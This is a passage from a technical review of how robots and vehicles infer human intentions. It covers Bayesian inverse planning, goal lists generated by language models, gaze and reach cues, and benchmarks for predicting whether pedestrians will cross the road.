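| 1. Goal now | 0.82 | **0.97** | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | **0.95** | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | **0.96** | 0.54 |

The latest-movement rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the paths were easy to interpret. It failed just after the dot had passed a wall with a gap, when the dot's last few steps fitted goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the dot had not taken the shortcut to B through the gap. The rule doesn't use the earlier path, so it rated the two goals about equally. If the dot then turned clearly towards B, people immediately rated B as more likely, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the changing-goal model matched people's ratings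 in both cases.

The kitchen example shows the same trade-off. After the woman took two steps left and one right, the probability that she was heading for the fridge was 0.10 if her goal was assumed to be fixed, and 0.41 if the model allowed a one-in-four chance of her goal changing. Under the latest-movement rule it is 0.69, and it would be the same if she had stepped right only to avoid a chair.

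A wrong assumption about goals can also distort the rationality parameter, β. The model with a fixed goal could explain detours only as noise, so it fitted people's judgements best with β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals. A robot using the lower value would learn less from every step, including purposeful ones.

In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they assign one final goal to the whole path, and so give the same answer for every point along it. The best-fitting chance of a goal change at each step rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Since the value differed this much in the same mazes when the question changed, a designer shouldn't assume that either number holds in a kitchen.

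The third experiment favoured subgoals because in some cases the dot detoured through the same spot on every journey, and people came to expect the detour. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model, which Baker and colleagues had to extend for this task, accounted for each detour as a change of goal and predicted that more detours would occur at random.

Adding subgoals is risky because a long enough chain of them can explain any path. Bayes' rule offers some protection if complicated goals start with a low prior. Suppose the robot gives a prior of 0.05 to "the kettle by way of the fridge" and 0.95 to "straight to the kettle", and a walk past the fridge is ten times as likely if the person has the first goal. The probability of the first goal rises to 0.34 after one such walk, 0.84 after two and 0.98 after three. People's judgements followed a similar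 pattern. They were more likely to infer a subgoal when the detour was long and when the dot repeated it from different starting points, and they didn't infer one when a wall explained the detour.

No single assumption matched people's judgments best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues also calculated the probability of all the movements in each experiment under each model, and in all three experiments the model with the highest probability also best matched people's judgments. A designer could choose an assumption by doing the same calculation with recordings of people in real kitchens. The correlations are less useful for this choice because they measure agreement with people who watched dots in a maze, and observers can be wrong.

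Goals change often in settings like hospitals, where staff respond to emergencies as they arise. Ong, Quieta and Basura (2020), in *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, built a model for such settings. It tracks the probability of each possible intention and uses these probabilities to predict where a nurse will go, so that a robot can plan its path. They report that it performed excellently when human players controlled a simulated nurse. A real ward would probably be harder, because a nurse may turn round to answer a call the robot can't hear. A constant chance of changing goals at each step also seems a poor description of a ward, where one alarm can change several people's goals at once.

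### What the person believes

The calculations so far assume that the woman knows where everything is. Suppose someone moved the kettle to the fridge side of the room last night, and she steps left. If the robot assumes she knows about the move, the kettle's probability falls to 0.23 (with β = 1 and equal priors), and the sink becomes the most likely goal at 0.54. If the robot allows a 50 per cent chance that she doesn't know, the kettle is the most likely goal at 0.56.

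Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this kind of inference with a story about food trucks. A student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected a Mexican truck to be round the corner. A list of possible goals drawn only from the objects present would have missed his goal, because the Mexican truck wasn't there.

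Their model starts with a prior over combinations of beliefs and desires, and computes the likelihood of each combination in three parts:

1. what the person can see from where he stands
2. how seeing it changes his beliefs
3. which action he would then probably take, given his desires and the cost of walking

Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with the average judgements of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the student always knows the true state of the world, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. This version did worse even on desires because what the student's actions show about his desires depends on what he believes. His detour is evidence that he wants Mexican food only if he could have believed the truck was there. A rule based on movement alone, with weights fitted to people's answers, had a correlation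 almost as high as the full model's for beliefs (0.77) but a much lower one for desires (0.62).

In a second experiment, people watched a customer search for lunch and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the alternatives. A robot that can't see into the fridge could use the same reasoning. If the woman opens the door, looks in, closes it and fetches her coat, the robot could infer that there is probably no milk.

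Considering a person's beliefs as well as her goals makes the list of possibilities much longer. With ten goals and five possible beliefs about the kitchen, the robot has 50 combinations to evaluate, and she may update her beliefs every time she looks round. Considering beliefs may not be worthwhile in a room where nothing ever moves.

### Goals about other people

Suppose a man in the same kitchen pulls a chair out of the woman's way. If the robot's list of possible goals contains only objects, the robot will infer that he wanted the chair, and may then stop in the space he cleared for her.

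Ullman and colleagues treat helping and hindering as goals defined by someone else's reward. The helper's reward is

ρₒ × (the other person's expected reward) − (the cost of the helper's own action)

where ρₒ is positive for helping and negative for hindering. Its size says how much the helper cares about the other person compared with their own effort. The definition doesn't mention any particular movement, so it covers pushing someone towards a goal, clearing an obstacle and stepping aside. It does require a model of what the other person wants, so the robot has to infer both people's goals together.

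In a test of the idea, 20 adults watched 96 clips of a large figure and a small one in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one, and in half the scenarios it could also move a boulder. Viewers chose whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one. Overall, inverse planning correlated with their judgements at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model built from ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance. The cue model was slightly better at recognising flower and tree goals, but it scored 0.44 on telling helping from hindering, against 0.73 for inverse planning. Its overall correlation fell to 0.42 when it was trained on scenarios without a moving boulder and tested on those with one.

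The definition misses some help that people recognise. In one scenario, the small figure had almost reached the flower when the large one came up and pushed it a step closer. Viewers took this as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small figure hardly needed the push and the large one could have saved its effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are unlikely to succeed, and their model can't represent this either.

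### Lists that a machine writes and revises

In most of this work, a designer still writes the list of goals the system considers. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a 2024 paper, calls it unreasonable to expect anyone to think of every goal in advance. The alternative is for the system to propose goals as it goes along and then weigh them.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* does this from actions alone. In its version of the block-words task, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 candidates. After each move, the program proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to remove words that no longer fit the person's moves. If someone stacks "i" on "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put a "t" on the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take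 the "t" off again to use the "p".

The guesses of 100 people overlapped slightly more with this method's guesses than with those from exact inference over the full list (0.35 against 0.31, where 1 is identical and two groups of people score 0.44). The best match came from a version that kept only two samples at a time. That saves a great deal of computation, but the program, like people, tended to stick with a misleading word when the first few letters suggested it.

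Language models can propose goals in less structured settings. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates 20 hypotheses about a colleague's taste in food and estimates how likely various actions would be under each. The program then updates the probability of each hypothesis as she acts. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to conversation, where a shopper's goal might begin as "buy cake ingredients", become "vanilla cake for 12", and later include "no dairy". Its method, GOOD, uses a language model to add goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. One version ranks them by repeatedly asking the model which of two sets of goals is more likely and counting each set's wins and losses.

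Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking separately, on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates, pairwise ranking chose it every time, while simpler prompts chose it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, the accuracy of pairwise ranking fell to 33 per cent, about the same as the other methods they tried. In this small test, at least, the main difficulty was generating the right answer as a candidate.

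Ghose and colleagues combine actions with language in a method called BALI, which they tested on a robot that helps someone cook. The person states a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and the two then take turns. At each turn, the program does the following:

1. It records the person's latest action and summarises the interaction in one sentence.
2. A language model revises the list of possible dishes and scores how well each fits the person's actions and words.
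3. If the program is uncertain enough, it asks a question, choosing the one whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most.
4. It looks a few moves ahead and scores possible actions by how useful they would be across all the dishes still on the list.
5. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, and the cycle begins again.

The program measures its uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero when one goal is certain and highest, at log n, when all n goals are equally likely. It asks a question when H > C × log n, where C represents how disruptive an interruption would be. C is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. In the kitchen example, the goals have probabilities of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09 after one step left, and entropy is 73 per cent of its maximum. After two steps, it is 36 per cent. If C were 0.5, the robot would ask after the first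 step but not after the second.

The main test was 967 simulated meals drawn from 30 recipes, averaging about 23 steps each. The robot was given the 30 recipes in the closed condition, but had to generate its own list of possible recipes in the open condition. Extra steps are unnecessary actions, all of which were caused by the robot in this test.

| Method | Goal list | Extra steps per meal | Top guess right | True goal in top three |
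|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Generated | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | Generated | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | Generated | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI, with questions | Generated | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| GOOD | 30 recipes | 4.98 | 49.1% | 82.1% |
| BALI, no questions | 30 recipes | 1.92 | 62.5% | 88.9% |
| BALI, with questions | 30 recipes | 1.64 | 64.0% | 90.3% |
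| BALI, with questions and known step orders | 30 recipes | 0 | 95.0% | 98.0% |

When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was right barely more often than GOOD's, but its robot made about a third as many mistakes. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from planning ahead and choosing actions that suited several dishes. But asking roughly two questions per meal improved the top guess considerably.

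A fixed list cut the mistakes by more than half, as expected when the true goal is certain to be on it. Surprisingly, when the robot could ask questions, its top guess was right more often with a list it wrote itself (75 per cent) than with the fixed list (64 per cent). This may be because a dish described in the program's own words is easier to count as correct than one exact recipe out of 30. Extra steps are the more relevant measure for a robot that has to stay out of the way.

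One of the timing results is also hard to accept. Ghose and colleagues report that, with a generated list and questions, the robot's last wrong guess came 6 to 7 per cent of the way through. The robot would then have been right at least 93 per cent of the time, but they report that its top guess was right only 75 to 79 per cent of the time.

The test was also fairly easy for the open list. The recipes were ordinary pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model can readily suggest, and the simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot arm with three people from their research group, who said their actions aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise what they were doing. The system took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, and the woman in the kitchen could have taken about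 25 steps in that time.

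## Reading gaze and hand movement

If the robot carrying the washing waits for the woman to step towards the kettle, it has a second or two to get out of her way. It may have a little longer if it watches her eyes, because people doing manual tasks usually look at an object shortly before they touch it. But gaze is easy to misread, because people also look at many things they don't intend to touch.

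### How far the eyes lead the hand

People's eyes reach a target before their hands do, partly because eyes are light. *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, a review of how people reach for moving things, notes that a saccade (a rapid jump of the eyes) typically lasts 40 to 60 milliseconds. The arm has more inertia, and once it starts moving, the person is committed to a path.

Studies usually report that gaze leads the hand by about half a second, but they measure the lead to different events. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots with movable head cameras, cites earlier research showing that people look at a target 400 to 600 milliseconds before the corresponding hand movement. *Just-in-time* (Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues, 2024) reports that people look at an object about 600 milliseconds before handling it. For a reach that takes 0.8 seconds, a robot would have 1.2 to 1.4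 seconds between the look and the touch if the lead ends when the hand starts moving, but only about 0.6 seconds if it ends when the hand touches the object.

In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) found that gaze had a shorter lead over the hand than earlier studies had measured. They asked 25 people to make tea and a sandwich while counting backwards in ones or threes, and timed the lead for two of the tea-making actions, with ten people in each condition. Most looks came about half a second before the hand touched the object, but some came after it. The average lead was 0.18 seconds for people counting in ones and 0.08 seconds for people counting in threes, who also looked more at irrelevant objects. People who aren't counting may look further ahead. Still, the lead shrinks when people are preoccupied, which is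 when they are least likely to notice a robot. A designer should therefore give the robot enough stopping distance to be safe without this early warning.

Gaze also predicts an action only shortly before it happens. Keshava and colleagues analysed 48 people sorting 16 objects on a shelf in virtual reality. Three seconds before a grasp, people's looks were split about equally between the object they had just put down, other objects and other parts of the shelf. The share on the object they were about to pick up rose to 68 per cent at the moment of the grasp. About 0.7 seconds later, 40 per cent of looks were on the place where the object was going. Gaze is therefore good evidence of which object a person will pick up next, but weak evidence of their wider plan, such as whether someone looking at a kettle is making tea or soup.

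### From eye movements to objects

An eye tracker records gaze direction, often 30 or more times a second. The first step is to separate fixations, when the eyes rest on something, from saccades, the rapid movements between fixations. People see very little during a saccade, so passing over an object is not evidence of interest in it.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use two thresholds to identify fixations. Their system, built at Amazon, calculates how fast the gaze direction changes between samples and counts a stretch as a fixation if the speed stays below 30 degrees per second for at least 100 milliseconds. A jump of 10 degrees in 50 milliseconds is 200 degrees per second, so it is easy to exclude. At 30 samples a second, the gaze must move less than one degree between samples to count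 as a fixation, and 100 milliseconds is only three samples.

*Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMMA, a robot arm that people direct with their eyes. GAMMA registers a fixation only after the gaze has stayed within 15 pixels for two seconds. It is built for users who are pointing deliberately, and the long delay filters out casual glances. The delay would also make GAMMA too slow to anticipate a natural reach, since the hand would usually get there first.

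The system must next work out which object the person is looking at. Eye-tracking glasses record gaze as a point in the image from their own camera, which moves with the wearer's head. GAMMA uses printed markers to work out where that camera is, converts the gaze point to the robot's view and picks the nearest object within a set margin. Each conversion adds some error. In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) tested a similar process by asking people to look at four items on a menu and name them. The system identified the right item 81 per cent of the time. It usually mistook an item for its neighbour, and counting those mistakes as correct raised the figure to 92 per cent.

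The woman in the kitchen isn't wearing eye-tracking glasses, so the robot has to estimate her gaze from images of her face. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky, 2026) uses a gaze model with an average error of 10.41 degrees on a standard dataset. For an object two metres from her, that is about 37 centimetres. The robot could tell whether she is looking at the kettle or the fridge, but not whether she is looking at the kettle or the toaster beside it.

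Pooling samples helps when the choices are few and far apart. In a pretest by Cheng and colleagues, the model put people's gaze in the correct region (a robot's face or its tablet) only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Their system still detected when someone had finished reading a page in 77.6 per cent of cases, because it used the share of samples in each region over one second.

Head direction is easier to see than gaze, and sometimes it is all a camera can make out, as with a pedestrian across a road. But it is a less reliable guide to timing. *On the Visuomotor Behavior of Amputees and Able-Bodied People During Grasping* cites a block-copying task in which the head led the eyes by about 200 milliseconds or trailed them by about 50, depending on the instructions.

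### What the first part of a reach shows

The path of a person's hand as they reach is also evidence of their intention. Huang and Mutlu describe a 2015 system by Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah that predicted which object a person was reaching for, so that the robot could reach for a different one.

A simple way to make such a prediction is to ask how far out of its way the hand would have gone if it were heading for each object. This is the comparison that Masters and Sardina make for people walking. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, describe a version that earlier shared-autonomy systems used. With distance as the cost and β as its scale, it is

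P(g | path) ∝ exp(−β × (distance travelled + distance left to g − direct distance to g)) × P(g)

Suppose the woman's hand starts 60 centimetres from both the kettle and a mug, and moves straight towards the kettle. The reach takes one second, starting and ending slowly. With equal priors and β = 0.3 per centimetre, the probability that she is reaching for the kettle rises as follows.

| Time since the hand set off | Distance covered | Kettle and mug 30 cm apart | Kettle and mug 10 cm apart |
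|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 s | 25% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 s | 50% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.64 s | 75% | 0.99 | 0.67 |

These probabilities come from the model for an invented example, and real hands take less tidy paths. But they show how much the robot's confidence depends on the spacing between objects. The robot can be fairly confident halfway through the reach, with half a second left, when the objects are well apart, but it is still unsure with a quarter of the distance to go when they are close together.

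Suppose the woman's eyes land on the kettle half a second before her hand does, when her hand is already halfway there. Gaze then adds little if the objects are far apart, because the hand's path already shows which one she is reaching for. It could add a lot if they are close together, but those are also the objects that gaze trackers most often confuse.

### Combining gaze with movement

Bayes' rule can use both kinds of evidence at once. In the filter that Genua and colleagues use, the belief in each goal at time t is

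bₜ(g) ∝ P(Mₜ | g) × P(Zₜ | g) × bₜ₋₁(g)

Here M is the direction of the movement, Z is the gaze and bₜ₋₁ is the belief from the previous moment. Each likelihood is a bell curve that peaks when the observation matches what the system would expect for that goal. Because the curve falls off gradually, the system doesn't have to assign every fixation to a single object, and a look between the kettle and the toaster can count partly for each.

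After the woman's first step to the left, the probabilities that she wanted the kettle, sink or fridge were 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09. If people look at the thing they want with a probability of 0.6, and at each of the other two with a probability of 0.2, then a look at the kettle as she steps raises its probability to 0.87. A look at the fridge instead lowers the kettle's probability to 0.58 and raises the fridge's to 0.23, so the kettle is still the most likely goal.

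Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, given the goal, gaze and movement are independent of each other and each sample is independent of the last. The second assumption is wrong for gaze, because a single fixation of 300 milliseconds produces nine samples at 30 a second. If each sample favours the kettle by three to one and the filter counts them separately, one glance favours it by nearly 20,000 to one. A designer can avoid this by updating the belief once per fixation.

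Two common safeguards limit the damage. Genua and colleagues blend each new belief with the previous one, giving the previous one a weight of 20 per cent. Jain and Argall assume a 10 per cent chance at each step that the person has switched goals. With six goals, each goal therefore starts every update with a probability of at least 0.02, so the filter can recover from a wrong conclusion.

Genua and colleagues tested their filter with 20 people with an average age of 22. Each person used a game controller to steer a distant robot arm, watching through its camera while a tracker on the monitor followed their eyes. They had to pick three items out of a container in a set order, and the filter considered six possible goals. As the filter became more certain of the person's goal, the robot took over more of the movement. Each person did two trials with this system and two with each of two alternatives,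 neither of which used gaze. One alternative helped move the arm towards nearby objects. The other was given the target in advance but left the person in control until the arm was close to it.

| Average per item | Gaze and movement | Known target, late help | Help towards nearby objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pick up | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Distance the gripper moved | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
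| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

These large differences don't measure what gaze contributes. The second system knew the target from the start and still took more than twice as long, so much of the advantage probably came from helping earlier. Genua and colleagues leave a comparison with movement alone to future work. Their filter became 90 per cent confident in a goal after 2.6 seconds on average, but they don't report how often that goal was the right one. Participants rated the filter and the known-target system about equally for control and predictability.

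### A robot that acted on a glance

*Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015) tested whether gaze alone could predict what a person would ask for. The study used recordings of customers asking a partner to add ingredients to a sandwich, one at a time, from 23 on a table. Guessing that the customer would ask for the last ingredient they had looked at was right 65 per cent of the time. A classifier that also used the number and length of the looks was right 76 per cent of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke. The total time spent looking at an ingredient was the most useful of its four measures.

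Huang and Mutlu then put this classifier in a robot arm that served fruit smoothies. Twenty-four customers wore eye-tracking glasses and ordered from a menu of 12 fruits. The robot planned a movement when its confidence in a predicted fruit passed 0.36 and began to move at 0.43, going further as its confidence grew. It picked up a fruit only after the customer had asked for it.

The robot's predictions were right only 56 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent on the recordings. Even so, it grasped the requested fruit an average of 6.3 seconds after the request, compared with 8.8 seconds for a version that waited to be asked. When it guessed wrong, it still took only 7.4 seconds, mainly because many of the wrong fruits were next to the right one.

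The robot could make so many errors without causing much trouble because it acted on its guesses only in ways it could easily reverse. The layout also helped, since moving towards the wrong fruit took little time and put nobody at risk. A robot that crossed a kitchen on a 56 per cent guess might step into someone's path. How much a system should do at a given level of confidence is a separate decision, but this study shows that the accuracy it needs depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

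### Passing gaze to vision-language models

The smoothie robot's classifier learned from a single kind of task. Newer systems pass gaze to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and can use general knowledge of what people do with objects. GAMMA draws numbered dots on the robot's camera image where the user looked. It then prompts the model to name the objects near the dots and work out what the user wants done with them. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the robot should open the microwave first, even though the person looked at it second.

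Tay and colleagues compared five models. The best identified the intended task 94 per cent of the time in 30 tabletop scenes they set up, and 73 per cent of the time in 45 more varied scenes from a robotics dataset. The second test was multiple choice with ten options, so an open-ended version would be harder. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

Six students then used GAMMA and a simpler system in which they moved the arm by looking at buttons on a screen. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time, but four of the six preferred the buttons. GAMMA usually identified their intention correctly but often failed to grasp the object properly. With the buttons, they could correct mistakes themselves.

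Accuracy is lower in some settings. *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026) describes smart glasses with no display, whose wearers select an object by looking at it. They selected the right object in 53 per cent of trials and corrected 58 per cent of the errors by speaking, for a total success rate of about 80 per cent. *Gaze2HOI* (2026) uses gaze in first-person video to infer what each hand is about to do, then forecasts how the hands and objects will move. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, but had difficulty predicting exactly where someone would put an object down.

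Gaze data can also help train a robot that won't have access to anyone's gaze when it works. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while they controlled a two-armed robot remotely, and drew a crosshair at that point on the training images. When the robot worked alone, a small program predicted where a person would have looked. The average success rate over six tasks rose from 26.3 to 56.0 per cent.

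In one of those tasks, catching a rolling ball, the robot succeeded 52 per cent of the time with the predicted gaze, 14 per cent with no crosshair and 12 per cent with the crosshair on the ball's current position. With the crosshair about half a second ahead of the ball, it succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Each condition had 50 attempts, so the difference between 52 and 38 per cent could be chance, but the results suggest that gaze helped largely because people look where the ball is going. The study didn't test whether a robot can infer the intentions of someone standing in front of it.

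### When gaze misleads

People look at obstacles to avoid them. Martinez-Cedillo and colleagues note that walkers look at the ground a few steps ahead, and for longer when it is uneven. If a chair stands between the woman and the sink and she looks at it, the robot should estimate how likely that look would be under each goal already on its list, rather than add the chair as a new goal. If the probability that she would look at the chair is 0.3 on her way to the sink and 0.05 on her way to either the kettle or the fridge, one look raises the probability that she is going to the sink from 0.33 to 0.75.

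People also look at the robot. One of the six people in the GAMMA study kept glancing at it, probably to monitor what it was doing. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a look at the robot's face meant that the person had finished reading. A designer should categorise looks at the robot separately and leave them out of the estimate of the person's goal, though they may be useful evidence that the person has noticed the robot. These looks could also create a feedback loop. If the robot moves towards a kettle and the person looks to see where it is going, the robot may take that look as confirmation that the person wants the kettle. Giving less weight to looks that begin just after the robot moves would reduce this risk.

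People sometimes look at an object only to check on it, not because they are about to reach for it. A person who has just put a mug down may glance back to see that it is steady, and someone following a recipe may keep looking at what is already in the bowl. The robot can allow for this by tracking the person's hands and giving less weight to looks at an object they have just released. The sandwich study also found that total looking time is more reliable evidence than the latest glance.

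Conversely, people don't always look at what they want. In 23 of the 62 episodes that the sandwich classifier got wrong, the tracker recorded no look at the requested ingredient. Some customers may have chosen it during an earlier turn, and the tracker may have missed other looks. A woman in her own kitchen knows where the kettle is and may hardly need to look for it. The gaze model should therefore give every goal a reasonable chance of producing no look, so that the robot doesn't rule out the kettle just because she hasn't glanced at it.

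Finally, trackers drift, especially when glasses slip down the wearer's nose. Martinez-Cedillo and colleagues recalibrated theirs before each task. Between calibrations, a system can gradually widen the bell curve for gaze so that it relies less on an old calibration. Larger and better-separated targets also help. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026), Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven attach printed pictograms to objects, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup, and ask the user to look at the symbol for a set time. Their system identified the object and task correctly in up to 97.9 per cent of measurements.

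That works for users who want to be understood. Bystanders haven't agreed to wear a tracker, calibrate it or stare at symbols, and many people would object to a robot studying their eyes. Around bystanders, the robot should treat gaze as a rough hint about direction and rely mainly on how they move.

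## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross the road

A car that misjudges a pedestrian at the kerb can kill her, so researchers have studied this case closely. Most of their predictors are neural networks trained on thousands of short clips filmed from cars, each labelled by whether the pedestrian went on to cross. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to give higher scores to people who crossed and lower scores to everyone else. Nobody specifies why people cross, and the predictors don't model pedestrians' goals, trade-offs or planning. The network might learn that people facing the road often step into it, or it might pick up a pattern that holds only on the streets in the recordings.

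Learned predictors often do badly on recordings from a new place. Inverse planning can work on a street nobody has filmed, but only if the designer has listed the right goals. In 2018, a test car killed a woman whose goal was missing from its software.

### The recordings and the usual test

*Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), one of the field's two dominant datasets. It has 346 clips of 5 to 10 seconds from several places in North America and Europe, with boxes drawn around 2,786 pedestrians. For 686 of them, labels also describe behaviour, such as whether the person is walking, looking, nodding or gesturing. Other labels cover the scene, including traffic lights and crosswalks. JAAD describes the car's speed only in categories such as "moving slow" and "decelerating".

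Two years later, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) released a larger dataset, Pedestrian Intention Estimation (*PIE*). It covers more than six hours of driving in Toronto, all in clear weather, with 1,842 labelled pedestrians and the car's measured speed.

The usual test comes from *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos). A model sees 16 frames, or about half a second of video, and predicts whether the person will start to cross in front of the car one to two seconds later. For someone who never crosses, the one to two seconds are counted back from the last frame in which the person is visible, according to *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025). The JAAD dataset comes in two versions, one with only the 686 people who have behaviour labels and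 a full one that adds 2,100 people who don't cross.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

Suppose a model watches 100 pedestrians, of whom 30 cross. It predicts 25 crossings and is right about 20 of them.

- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Here it is 0.85, from 20 correct crossings and 65 correct non-crossings.
- Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, here 20/25 = 0.80. Low precision means a car that often brakes for nothing.
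- Recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicts, here 20/30 = 0.67. The ten it missed are the people the car might hit.

A model that never predicted a crossing would still have an accuracy of 0.70, but its recall would be zero. An older model that *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) retrained on both datasets together had the opposite problem. It predicted a crossing for practically everyone in JAAD, which gave it a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20.

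All three measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the model predicts a crossing. Lowering it catches more crossers but causes more false alarms. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over every possible threshold. The curve plots the share of crossers caught against the share of non-crossers wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank people the wrong way round. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so AUC does not measure calibration.

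### The best results in 2026

Landry and Akhloufi's model, TrajFusionNet+, predicts where the pedestrian and the car will go next and combines these predictions with images and a map of nearby people, vehicles and road. ADAPT, which Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, adds estimates of depth and body pose. Both teams trained a separate model for each dataset.

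| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ADAPT | PIE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | JAAD, full | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| ADAPT | JAAD, full | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| ADAPT | JAAD, behaviour labels only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Of these models, the one with the highest recall on PIE still misses about one crosser in eight. Progress has also slowed, since Landry and Akhloufi's comparison includes a 2022 model that already had an accuracy of 0.92 on PIE. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the published scores imply that roughly two-thirds of those clips end in a crossing. Always predicting a crossing would therefore give an accuracy of about 0.65.

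Li and colleagues report higher scores on the full JAAD set, with an accuracy of 0.93 and an AUC of 0.96. But their model takes the datasets' labels as input, including where the person is looking and what gesture they are making. A real car would have to recognise these itself and would make some errors. The 2,100 extra pedestrians in the full set also have no behaviour labels, and none of them cross, so the model could learn to predict "not crossing" whenever the labels are missing.

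Much of these models' predictive power comes from the car's own speed. Without speed as an input, TrajFusionNet+'s recall on PIE falls from 0.88 to 0.76, and the accuracy of Li and colleagues' model falls from 0.90 to 0.83. One likely reason is that human drivers slow down when they expect someone to cross, in which case the network's output partly reflects the driver's prediction. A driverless car can't rely on this cue in the same way, because it has to predict the crossing before it has a reason to slow down.

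### Crossing and intending to cross

Papers on these datasets usually call the task "crossing intention prediction", but they predict whether the person crosses. To find out what pedestrians in PIE intended, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues ran a large experiment with human observers. Their paper, *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, reports that 519 people intended to cross and did, 894 intended to cross and didn't, and 429 did not intend to cross.

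Apparently, 68 per cent of the people who didn't cross wanted to. A network trained on the "crossed" label learns to give them low scores, just as it does for people waiting for a bus. Whether they cross depends partly on the traffic, including the car that is filming them. A woman waiting for a gap will probably stay where she is if the car keeps coming and step out if it slows down. Her low score therefore means only that people like her didn't cross in front of the filming cars, given how those cars were driven. If a driverless car slows down for, say, a turn ahead, she may think it is letting her cross.

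In the summer of 2026, researchers from two German universities tested an automated shuttle with people on a campus in Chemnitz. Preliminary results in idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) indicate that how the shuttle braked and where it stopped strongly affected how people experienced the encounter. Whether the shuttle was in automated, manual or remotely operated mode made no significant difference. These findings describe people's impressions, so they don't show how many would have stepped out.

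A car would ideally estimate both whether a pedestrian wants to cross and how likely they are to do so for each speed the car might choose. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, partly address this by treating intention estimation, action prediction and the assessment of risky events as separate tasks with their own measures.

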